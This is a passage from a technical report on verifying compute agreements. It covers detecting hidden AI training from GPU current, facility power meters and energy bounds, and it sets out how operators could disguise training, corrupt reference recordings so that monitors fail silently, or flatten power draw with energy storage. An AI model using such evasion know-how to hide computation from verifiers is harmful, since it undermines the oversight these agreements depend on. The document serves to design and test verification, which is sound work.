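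Two design choices limit how widely the 97% result applies. The inference recordings contain only forward passes over batches of text, which resemble prefill. This makes the comparison strict, because prefill is the part of inference most similar to training, but it leaves out decode, where a real server spends much of its time. Gargiulo and Kulp also set up every training run so that each recording included at least one complete update. The result therefore does not apply to training whose updates are more than five seconds apart.

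### What it costs to hide from the probe

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training under four disguises. A forest trained only on the original recordings caught all training under one disguise, but only 30–74% under the hardest, depending on the model. They then gave the forest examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the hardest.

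The forest missed so many of these because it calculates its features over the whole five seconds, and in the hardest disguise the update took up only about 1% of that time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for a single dip. It takes the lowest 20-millisecond average of the current and compares it with the median:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

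A flat signal has a depth near 0, and recordings with the hardest disguise typically reached 0.68. An idle moment can also produce a deep dip, so the rule requires that most of the signal's power at that point lie below 10 kilohertz, as it does in an update but not on an idle chip. This rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to 98–100%. Its threshold was chosen so that it added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it did add some on recordings kept aside for testing.

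The disguises also reduced training throughput, by 28–69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the four models where this was measured. A run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326. The operator could make up for this by using more chips, but that would add hidden activity that a verifier might find. The hardest disguise reduced throughput by 34–69% and allowed training to change only a small fraction of the model's parameters, so it suits fine-tuning better than pretraining.

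These penalties apply to four disguises that were not tailored to the dip rule. Gargiulo and Kulp do not present these disguises as a full test against a determined operator, and they name disguises that keep the flexibility of full fine-tuning as important future work.

### Learning only the declared work

A classifier needs examples of what it is supposed to find, and a verifier can never be sure of having seen every way to disguise training. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead that the operator declare what work its chips do and the verifier record the signal of each declared workload. Later activity has to match one of these recordings, and if it does not, inspectors look at the code. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be practical because much of the world's AI hardware runs inference on a small number of popular models. The subject of users' questions should hardly affect the signal,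 so a recording of a model answering questions about sports would also cover questions about cybersecurity. They did not know how much the signal of a single workload would vary.

Kimpson tested the idea with a current probe on one H200, recording 23.4 hours across 62 runs that used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this work alone. An isolation forest repeatedly splits its data at random and counts the splits needed to isolate each window of a recording. Unusual windows need fewer splits, so they get higher scores. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared decode and idling.

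The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training disguised in five ways, although it had no examples of training. It flagged 0.6% of declared decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows on a later test day.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor, which is closer to how a verifier would use it. The test day contained 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. The recordings cut 4 episodes short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 cases, an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

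The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It ran declared decode for less than half an hour. That run produced no alarms, but it was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during decode.

Kimpson's data partly answer Scher and Thiergart's question about variation. Across five decode runs on different days, the check flagged 5 of 850 windows, each at the very start of a run. But those recordings spanned several sessions. A reference made from about four minutes on a single day flagged 29% of decode on other days, so a verifier needs to record a workload more than once. The margin for detecting hidden work was also thin. The hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658, while the threshold was 0.629 and could have been as high as 0.641 with slightly different calibration data.

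### Loud and silent failures

The reference is the weakest point of the method because the operator controls the chip while the verifier records it. The reference can be wrong because somebody forgot a workload or because the operator tampered with it. Whether the verifier notices depends on whether the error affects the recordings used to train the model or those used to set the threshold.

Kimpson first left idling out of both. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier would know at once from the near-constant alarm that the reference was incomplete.

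Next, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings the model learned from but kept it in those used to set the threshold. The model then gave idling high scores because it was unlike the recordings it had learned from. Because the threshold must let 95% of the windows in the second set pass, it rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work, so the verifier would see the same result as from an honest operator.

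Training during the recording also makes the monitor fail silently. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. When training made up 7% of the recordings that the model learned from, the monitor treated full fine-tuning as normal and flagged none of it. Alarms on declared work did not increase in either case.

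A verifier can look for silent failures with a positive control, a test that should trigger an alarm. The verifier has the chip run some training openly and checks that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all such training. The monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single control would have exposed it.

However, a monitor can pass its controls and still miss hidden training. After Kimpson added the 18 training windows, the monitor still flagged over 99% of open training but completely missed the best-hidden run. Ordinary training is so unlike declared inference that the monitor will catch it even when the threshold is much too high. A useful control has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work would. This removes part of the method's advantage, because the verifier again has to imagine how an operator might disguise training, if only to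 test the monitor.

### The comparison with warhead templates

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead works. They can check for general attributes, such as plutonium, or compare the container's radiation with a template, which is a measurement of an item already accepted as a genuine warhead. A classifier that looks for signs of training is like the attribute check, and a reference recording is like the template.

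Kimpson draws the comparison because the hard part of a template system is showing that the template item is authentic. If the owner supplies a fake, every later fake will match it. Similarly, if the operator trains during the reference recording, later training will match that recording. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. Kimpson's experiment does not show how to create those conditions, and all of its reference recordings were Kimpson's own honest runs.

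Baker and colleagues suggested that the verifier make the reference recordings on its own hardware, where the operator could not tamper with them. This would require the signals to be similar enough from one chip to another. The telemetry results across GPU types are encouraging, but nobody has tested this for reference recordings of electrical current.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work does not look like what the operator declared, whereas an alarm from a classifier means that it looks like training. On the test day the chip also ran 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI computation, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of that time. A classifier raised no alarms on the same work. The monitor's score does not separate hidden training, open training and non-AI work either, since all three scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

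Whether this is a fault depends on the agreement. If the operator has promised to declare everything, an undeclared weather simulation is a discrepancy that inspectors should ask about, even though it is harmless. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry without establishing a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans. If the agreement restricts only training, the same alarm is a false alarm.

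Correctly identifying training steps does not prove that anyone trained a model. Some of Kimpson's runs went through the whole training cycle but discarded every update, so the model did not change. The monitor flagged every window of these runs. The classifiers would not have distinguished them from real training either, because Kimpson gave them these runs as examples of training. Current shows which calculations the chip performs, but a verifier would have to examine the model's weights to find out whether the results were kept.

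The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that no training is taking place. Reinforcement learning generates its practice attempts by ordinary decode, and a monitor that raises no alarm at decode for customers would presumably raise none here. None of the three experiments included reinforcement learning.

### Classifiers or reference recordings

Kimpson compared the two approaches on the same data. A classifier trained on labeled recordings of the same chip did nearly as well as the reference check. Both detected all 188 episodes, but the classifier falsely flagged 1.5% of declared decode windows, compared with 0.6% for the check. The classifier's weakest result was 76%, on one run under a disguise it had not seen.

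Classifiers built from another group's recordings did much worse. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings. The version trained on disguises caught three difficult hidden runs but also labeled all of the declared prefill as training. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three runs. A verifier could not have predicted from either version which mistake to expect. The difference in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with the 97% they reported.

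Much of the reference check's success therefore seems to come from recordings made on the monitored chip, which also benefit a classifier. Unlike a classifier, the reference check needs no examples of prohibited work to operate, but it does need a complete and honest declaration, and it cannot reveal what the undeclared work was. A classifier is the more natural choice for a cloud provider, whose tenants run whatever they like. Two states that have agreed to declare their workloads could use reference recordings, perhaps with a classifier to help inspectors decide which alarms to investigate first.

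Kimpson's higher detection rates are inconclusive because the disguises were different. Kimpson did not test the type of disguise that had caused the most trouble in both earlier experiments, and none of the five disguises it tested adapted to the detector.

### From one chip to a data center

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machine | One server with 8 GPUs | One GPU | One GPU |
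| Largest model trained | 70 billion parameters | 21 billion parameters | 168 million parameters |
| Inference tested | Many models, but no service to many users at once | Forward passes only | Decode and prefill of one model |
| Examples the detector needs | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and other work | Declared work |
| Meaning of an alarm | Training | Training | Undeclared work |

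A large training run uses thousands of chips in many servers. These chips have to exchange gradients, which may make the run easier to recognize. Detection in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment was better on servers with several GPUs, but nobody has tested these methods on chips in more than one server. Kimpson also did not try to monitor several GPUs with a single probe, which would save equipment but mix their signals.

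Real inference is more varied than anything in these experiments. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers mostly run the workloads themselves, with standardized software and data and on few kinds of hardware, so their accuracy may not hold in a commercial data center. The same is true of the 2026 experiments. Wang and colleagues varied the number of simultaneous requests, the length of prompts and answers, the numerical precision, the clock speed and the pattern of arrivals, and these changes affected the level or rhythm of the power draw. An operator that serves many models would have to declare a large number of such combinations, and Kimpson did not test how the size of the reference would grow.

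A verifier could monitor a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a hidden run used 10% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 50 would include none of them only about once in 200 attempts. The sample would have to change without notice, so that the operator could not keep the monitored chips free of training. False alarms would still be a burden. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 50 chips would produce about 136 a day, although a single alarm is very little evidence for a rate. The verifier could reduce this number by acting only when several chips raised alarms at the same time, which a large training run should cause but random errors should not.

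All of these methods require either opening the servers to attach probes or using chips whose telemetry the operator cannot forge. Kimpson and colleagues expect that agreements will rarely allow such close access to the hardware, so they examined whether a power meter for the whole facility could detect training instead.

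## Detecting a training run with a power meter on the whole facility

A meter on a data center's main supply cable measures the total power drawn by the equipment, from chips to fans and pumps, and cannot isolate any one chip's share. But the chips in a large training run wait for one another at every step, so their power use rises and falls together, and this pattern remains detectable in the total.

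### Why the swings of training add up

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published a power recording from a large training job on racks of H100 chips. They report that most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). The time between drops ranges from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

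*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s running in step would make a facility's power swing by 66.7 megawatts. That is 600 watts per chip, plus losses in the power equipment.

When chips work independently, their power swings partly cancel out. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 chips varies by 300 watts. If the chips vary in step, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, the variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 300 × 100 watts, or 30 kilowatts. Inference is closer to the second case, because different servers are answering different requests and are at different stages. Each copy of a large model does need several chips working in step, but in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026)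 expect smaller swings from inference because these groups are smaller than those in training. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states flatly that inference does not create similar patterns. That is probably right for ordinary user traffic, though some batch work may be an exception.

### A simulated data center

Facility-level recordings of large training runs are mostly trade secrets, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on simulated power data. They started from the model of training power in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each simulated run repeats its training step at a base rate between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. Power is high for 55–80% of each step, then drops by about 30%. The length of each step varies randomly by about 10%.

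They added a drift to the cadence to imitate hardware slowdowns. The cadence wanders from its base value and gradually returns, staying similar over about 50 steps.

The paper had to use its own model of the power drawn by inference. The model combines a constant load at half of peak power, random noise between 0.1 and 4 hertz for decode, and a short pulse for prefill at irregular intervals of about 12 seconds. It is deliberately noisy, so that inference varies more than training in the detector's frequency range, but at no steady frequency.

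In the simulated facility, one main job uses 90% of peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. In the honest version, the main job is inference and the eight small jobs still run, so the detector has to find one strong rhythm in the power draw among several weak ones.

### Following a line that moves

A spectrogram shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency over time. Kimpson and colleagues cut each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure the variation in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. With time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, a training run appears as a bright line that bends when the cadence drifts.

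A simpler test looks for a single peak in the spectrum of the whole recording. It caught 98% of runs with a steady base cadence, but only 59% when the cadence typically drifted by 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz, because drift spreads the line over many frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The tracker chooses one bin in each frame and looks for the path with the highest score:

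V = max [ Σ L(j, kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ] ÷ N

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength in that bin relative to the frame's median. The tracker scores a path by adding up the values of L along it, subtracting 1 for every bin the path moves, and dividing by the number of frames. "Max" means that it keeps the path with the highest score.

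A line 20 times as strong as the median scores about 3 points per frame (ln 20 ≈ 3), or about 2 if it shifts by one bin every frame. In noise, the bright spots are scattered, so a path loses points either by making long jumps or by passing through dim bins. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The tracker avoids trying all 23³⁶ possible paths by keeping only the best path to each bin in each frame.

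With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every unconcealed run when the drift was 0.4 hertz or less, 99% of them at 0.8 hertz, and 96% at 1.5 hertz, a drift wider than the whole search range. Each figure comes from 200 simulated training recordings and 200 honest ones. The threshold is rough because a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to only two of the honest recordings.

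### How fast the meter must be

Most meters report an average over some period, and averaging shrinks fast swings. Take a swing that follows the curve cos(2πft), where f is its frequency. Integrating it over a window of τ seconds, from −τ/2 to τ/2, and dividing by τ gives the share of the swing that remains at the middle of a peak:

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

At 1 hertz with a one-second average, this is sin(π) ÷ π, which is zero because every average contains exactly one full cycle, so the high and low parts cancel.

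| Averaging time | Left of a 0.5 Hz swing | Left of a 1 Hz swing | Left of a 1.5 Hz swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Nearly 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% |
| 15 minutes | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker still caught 94% of runs with half-second averages but only 32% with one-second averages.

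To show a cadence at its true frequency, the meter must also take at least two readings per cycle, so two readings a second are enough for cadences up to 1 hertz. At that rate, a faster cadence appears at a false, lower frequency, such as 0.7 hertz for a cadence of 1.3. This hardly affects the tracker, which only needs to find a line. Some meters filter out fast variations to avoid this, and they would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

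A verifier could easily buy such a meter, and the utility may already have one. Grid operators use phasor measurement units, which typically report 30 or 60 times a second. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) find them highly effective for monitoring oscillations between 0.1 and 2 hertz. With the utility's help, a verifier might detect a training rhythm without entering the site. The data center operator's own logs may be less useful, since those at Meta's large cluster record one-second averages.

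A 15-minute utility reading doesn't show the training cadence, only the average load and roughly when a large job started or stopped. Training tends to hold a steady high load for days or weeks, while user traffic rises and falls. A long flat stretch is therefore evidence of training, but weak evidence, because a long queue of batch inference would look the same. Even one-minute readings reveal little about the workload. The server that Latif and colleagues measured drew almost the same power while training a language model as it did in a GPU stress test, which multiplies matrices without doing useful work. Slow readings can help a verifier decide where to put a faster meter, and they are better suited to estimating total energy.

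### The cost of concealment

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. The simpler test did far worse. One kind of concealment hid 88% of windows from it without slowing training.

Two forms of concealment hid most windows from the tracker, one hiding 55% of them and the other 73%. Neither should slow the chips down, but both make the model learn less from the same amount of computation. To measure this loss, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model of 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, three times with each schedule. The form that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more computation to reach the same result as training without concealment, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for it. The form that hid 55% needed 267% more. On the same chips, a run that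 takes 100 days without concealment would take 193 days with the form that hid 73% of windows, before tuning, and 367 days with the other.

These overheads may not carry over to frontier models, which have thousands of times as many parameters. Even at small scale, a standard formula for training efficiency was well off, predicting 163% for the form of evasion with the higher overhead. An operator might also find an untested form with a lower overhead. The verifier, in turn, can improve the detector. A version that adds up the evidence from all paths instead of keeping the best one raised detection from 45% to 61% of windows for the higher-overhead form, and from 28% to 36% for the lower-overhead one.

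### Pooling the evidence over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest operator's facility averages 288 × 0.01, or about three, false alarms a day. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or 94%, so a verifier who acted on every alarm would wrongly accuse almost every honest operator on any given day.

A training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can add up weak evidence. A hidden run that the tracker detects in 27% of windows sets off about 78 alarms a day, while an honest facility would typically set off three. Some hidden runs are much harder to detect. The tracker detects them in only 2% of windows, which makes about six alarms a day, and an honest facility could produce that many by chance.

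Kimpson and colleagues use a test that also accounts for how high each window scores. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated honest ones and calculate p, roughly the share that score at least as high. They then give the window a weight of 1 ÷ (2√p), which is 5 if 1% of honest windows score at least as high and 0.5 if they all do. The verifier multiplies the weights as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows that score higher than all 5,000 simulated ones are enough to raise the alarm, because each has a weight of about 35.

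With this test, the verifier can check the product at any time, whereas a count of alarms has to be checked at a time fixed in advance. For an honest facility the weights average 1, so the product tends not to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated honest days the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The limit assumes that honest windows are independent of one another. A small permitted job that ran for weeks could violate this assumption by raising the score in every window.

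Kimpson and colleagues then simulated 200 day-long runs under each form of concealment. The test flagged 68% of the runs using the costlier form within an hour and all of them within six. For the cheaper form, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the other 13% would have gone undetected even with more time, because in 25 of those runs the weights were too low for the product to grow on average. The simulation drew each run's cadence at random, and detection varied widely with cadence, so a verifier should treat 87% as an average, not a minimum.

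### Other loads with a regular rhythm

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, an oscillating power controller, and inference requests arriving in regular bursts. They tested three classifiers that used more features of the power curve than the tracker does. The classifiers separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they labeled all five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. No analysis of a meter's readings can distinguish two jobs that draw power in the same pattern.

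Some legitimate inference may come close to such a pattern. Some operators run prefill on separate servers, which process one batch after another under constant demand. Others run inference offline in bulk, for example to score a model on a large set of test questions. Wang and colleagues recorded single chips and found that inference can settle into a regular cycle when a server keeps a constant number of requests in progress. However, a facility meter would pick up the cycle only if it were synchronized across thousands of chips, and separate copies of a model have no obvious reason to synchronize. Nobody has published a measurement that settles how often this happens.

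Hardware can also make power draw oscillate. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power controller of a single A100 produced an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. The controllers of 10,000 chips should act independently, so their combined swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, while a synchronized training swing would be 10,000 times that of one chip. Backup equipment can be more troublesome because a few large units serve the whole building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a two-hour oscillation of about 14.7 hertz, which the data center's owner traced to its uninterruptible power supplies. That frequency is well above the range the tracker searches.

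A verifier could list the frequencies at which each facility's power draw is known to fluctuate and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with noise from their own instruments. Making the list requires access to the hardware, and the verifier would miss any sign of training at those frequencies.

Permitted training is harder to deal with, because it produces a genuine training rhythm. The size of the power swing gives only a rough idea of the size of the job. In the simulations, power drops by about 30% in large training runs and 80% in fine-tuning, so a swing of 10 megawatts could come from a 33-megawatt training run or a 12.5-megawatt fine-tuning run. If an agreement allows the smaller job but not the larger, the verifier needs other evidence.

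### Power smoothing for the grid

Data center operators have their own reasons to remove the rhythm from their power draw. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies below about 2.5 hertz, and a large load that swings at one of these frequencies can set off oscillations far away. In 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida produced a 200-megawatt oscillation that was still 50 megawatts when it reached New England. Utilities have begun to limit such swings. According to Cheerla, the US utility Southern Company allows a data center's power to oscillate by no more than 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz.

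Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet such limits. Software can give the GPUs extra arithmetic whenever their power falls, which slows training by up to 5%. Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set floor. In a simulation based on the real training recording, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge during the quiet phase and discharge during the busy one, which avoids that waste but adds equipment. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs.

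Partial smoothing should not defeat the tracker, which compares the rhythm with the rest of the signal and does not need a large swing. The power floor on GB200 chips still lets their power vary over a range of at least 20% of its rated value. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, power equipment that removed half of the swing near the cadence lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Equipment that removed 90% or more near the middle of the search range lowered detection to between 45% and 63%.

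Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely. A facility with such a store could train a model while its main meter showed a constant load, even if the operator had installed the store only to satisfy the utility. The verifier would have to put a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which charges and discharges as the training load falls and rises.

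Moving the meter is simple when one energy storage system serves the whole building, but much harder when the storage is built into the racks, as NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes. A site with 55,000 chips in racks of 72 would have about 760 racks. A verifier could meter a random sample of them, but would lose much of the advantage of a single meter outside the computer hall.

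It is unclear how common this equipment will become. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the smoothing features in newer Nvidia racks last one or two years, depending on use, and gives this as a reason to use software instead. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia engineers, thought the expected life of the GB200 feature was reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years.

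Grid rules may also help the verifier, because a utility has to measure power oscillations to enforce a limit on them. Choukse and colleagues also want data centers to monitor their own power continuously for dangerous frequencies. These measurements would reveal the rhythm of a training run if someone other than the operator controls the instruments.

### Evidence from real facilities

No published experiment has tested the tracker on a real facility. The weakest part of the simulations is probably the model of inference, which Kimpson and colleagues did not check against measurements, although the alarm threshold depends on it. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be above 1%. A verifier could set the threshold from recordings of the facility, but would have to be sure that no training took place during the recordings. The simulations also leave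 out reinforcement learning and training in which the chips do not work in step.

The rhythm of a training run's power draw probably passes through ordinary power equipment. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) fed a real recording from a GPU cluster into a simulated power system. Variations of 1–2 hertz reached the grid connection, and some were amplified. Most public recordings are sampled too slowly to test the idea further. Fischer, Alden and colleagues found over 1,400 rack-level power recordings of AI training in *Data Center Developments for Flexible Generation Dispatch*, all with one reading a second.

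The best evidence from a working facility comes from the US utility Dominion Energy. In July 2025 its operators noticed power swings of 10–15 megawatts on a transmission line in Virginia after another line went out of service. They first suspected that the grid had become unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data center and found that they had begun before the outage, which had only redirected the power onto one line.

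The utility's instruments had recorded the data center's load for about a year, since it first drew power. The load oscillated at 0.7 hertz in the summer of 2024 but not afterward. The most common frequency after that was 0.2 hertz, and a 0.4-hertz oscillation appeared nearly a year after recording began. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The frequency of the 0.2-hertz oscillation varied continuously in December 2024, much like the drift that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, but was steady in 2025.

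This record supports the central idea of the method, since a rhythm of 10–15% of the site's rated power reached the grid and the utility's existing instruments detected it. It also suggests that the search range is too narrow, because a 0.2-hertz rhythm is below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 hertz. The largest training jobs, which a verifier would most want to find, may have even slower rhythms. Abrupt swings also produce weaker lines at multiples of their frequency, so the tracker might still detect a 0.2-hertz rhythm at 0.6 hertz. The verifier could also use longer frames to search lower frequencies.

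Mishra and colleagues do not say what the data center was computing, so readers cannot tell from their paper whether any of the three rhythms came from training. Later work has not filled this gap. In November 2026 Cheerla cataloged 19 published field observations of large computing loads and attributed only one, the Dominion record, to a data center's own working cycle. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real training run on many GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware.

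## Estimating how much computation took place from energy, heat and satellite images

Regular fluctuations in a data center's power draw can reveal a training run, but not whether it exceeded a limit such as 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations can be estimated by dividing the energy the chips used by the energy per operation. This estimate is uncertain because the energy per operation can vary more than twentyfold on a single chip, depending on the operator's choices, which a power meter cannot detect.

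### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 in 60 variants, which differed in the number format, the data and where the chip kept the data. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. At those rates, A100s that drew 100 megawatts for a day could have performed between 4 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A limit of 10²⁴ operations falls within that range, so nobody could tell from the energy reading alone whether the site had exceeded it.

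A chip uses energy for arithmetic when its transistors switch. The energy per operation is

r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

where α is the share of the circuits that switch in one clock cycle, C is the electrical capacitance of those circuits (how much charge they take to switch at a given voltage), N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. The clock speed does not appear. A faster clock draws more power but completes more operations in the same proportion, so the cost of each one changes only if the voltage changes too.

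The number format has the largest effect on the energy per operation. A chip can represent a number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and let the chip complete more operations per cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues changed only the format, the energy per operation changed by a factor of 13.5. Changing only the data changed it by a factor of 1.88, because some values make more transistors switch than others. Changing where the data was stored in memory changed it by only 4%, but location would probably matter much more in work such as decode, which moves a lot of data for each operation. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the voltage on their machine, but they estimate that it changes the energy by a factor of about 1.5, since chips typically vary their voltage by about 10% in either direction and the energy depends on its square: (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

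The operator controls all of these, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can produce exactly the same power curve as many that each use little. This ambiguity remains even though Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter throughout, so a more precise meter would not help.

The legal definition of an operation can make it harder to estimate computation from energy use. The lapsed US executive order counted integer and floating-point operations equally, regardless of bit length. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would use less energy for the same number of operations under the order.

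### How much hidden work a power meter leaves room for

A verifier usually has both a power reading and the operator's declaration of some of the work. The verifier can then ask how much extra work the operator could have done without using more energy than the declared work alone might have used. Kimpson and colleagues express the answer as β, which is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the energy reading, divided by the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at its published peak speed, in the declared number format. A β of 0.5 means that the hidden work could be as much as half of that capacity.

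The bound assumes that nobody can falsify the meter readings and that the declared work ran in the declared format. The verifier cannot confirm from power readings that the work ran, and would need a separate method to do so.

Energy limits hidden work because every hidden operation adds to the total. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, including the case where the declared operations were expensive and the chip's idle power was high. If they were in fact cheap and the idle power was low, the difference could have paid for hidden operations. Time is the other limit, since hidden work has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. The smaller of the two limits applies:

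β = min [ s × h + b, γ × (1 − h) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared work as a share of the machine's capacity | 0.42 in the worst case |
| s | Highest minus lowest energy of a declared operation, divided by the lowest energy of a hidden one | 2.14 |
| b | Hidden work that the uncertainty in idle power could pay for, as a share of capacity | 0.26 |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by peak speed in the declared format | 2 |
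| β* | Largest value of β for any h | 1.16 |

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about what it cost. The time limit falls with h, because a busy machine has less room. β is therefore largest where the two are equal, at h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), and its value there is

β* = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

In the A100 example, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit ones. A declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. To find the cost of a hidden operation, Kimpson and colleagues added more and more work to a fixed ten-second window and measured how much the energy rose. The lowest cost consistent with their data was 0.51 picojoules. This is less than the 0.786 in the earlier test because the chip draws its idle power anyway, and an added operation does not have to pay for it. So

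s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

A chip without any work drew between 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings, the range is 41.2 watts wide. At its published peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the A100 would spend 159 watts on operations of 0.51 picojoules each, so

b = 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26

The published peak for 8-bit numbers is 624 trillion operations a second, which makes γ equal to 2. The result is

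β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The hidden work could exceed what the machine can do in its declared format over the whole period, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

The figure of 1.16 is a deliberately pessimistic estimate. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the least energy-intensive hidden work and the lowest idle power, and a real chip may be unable to reach all three at once. It also uses published peak speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, γ is 1.25 and β* falls to 0.91. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful.

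To see how much of this room an operator could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs on another A100 with runs that contained hidden work. A run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at a declared load where the formula allows 0.72. It passed narrowly, with one repeat within 1% of the threshold. For this chip and this kind of meter, the true maximum is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

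### Assumptions that lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β* would fall if the verifier knew more about the declared work or could make assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table includes the assumptions from the rows above it.

| Added assumption | β* |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The verifier runs the declared work again on its own hardware, knows the clock speed, voltage and data location the operator used, and finds the energy per operation to within 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
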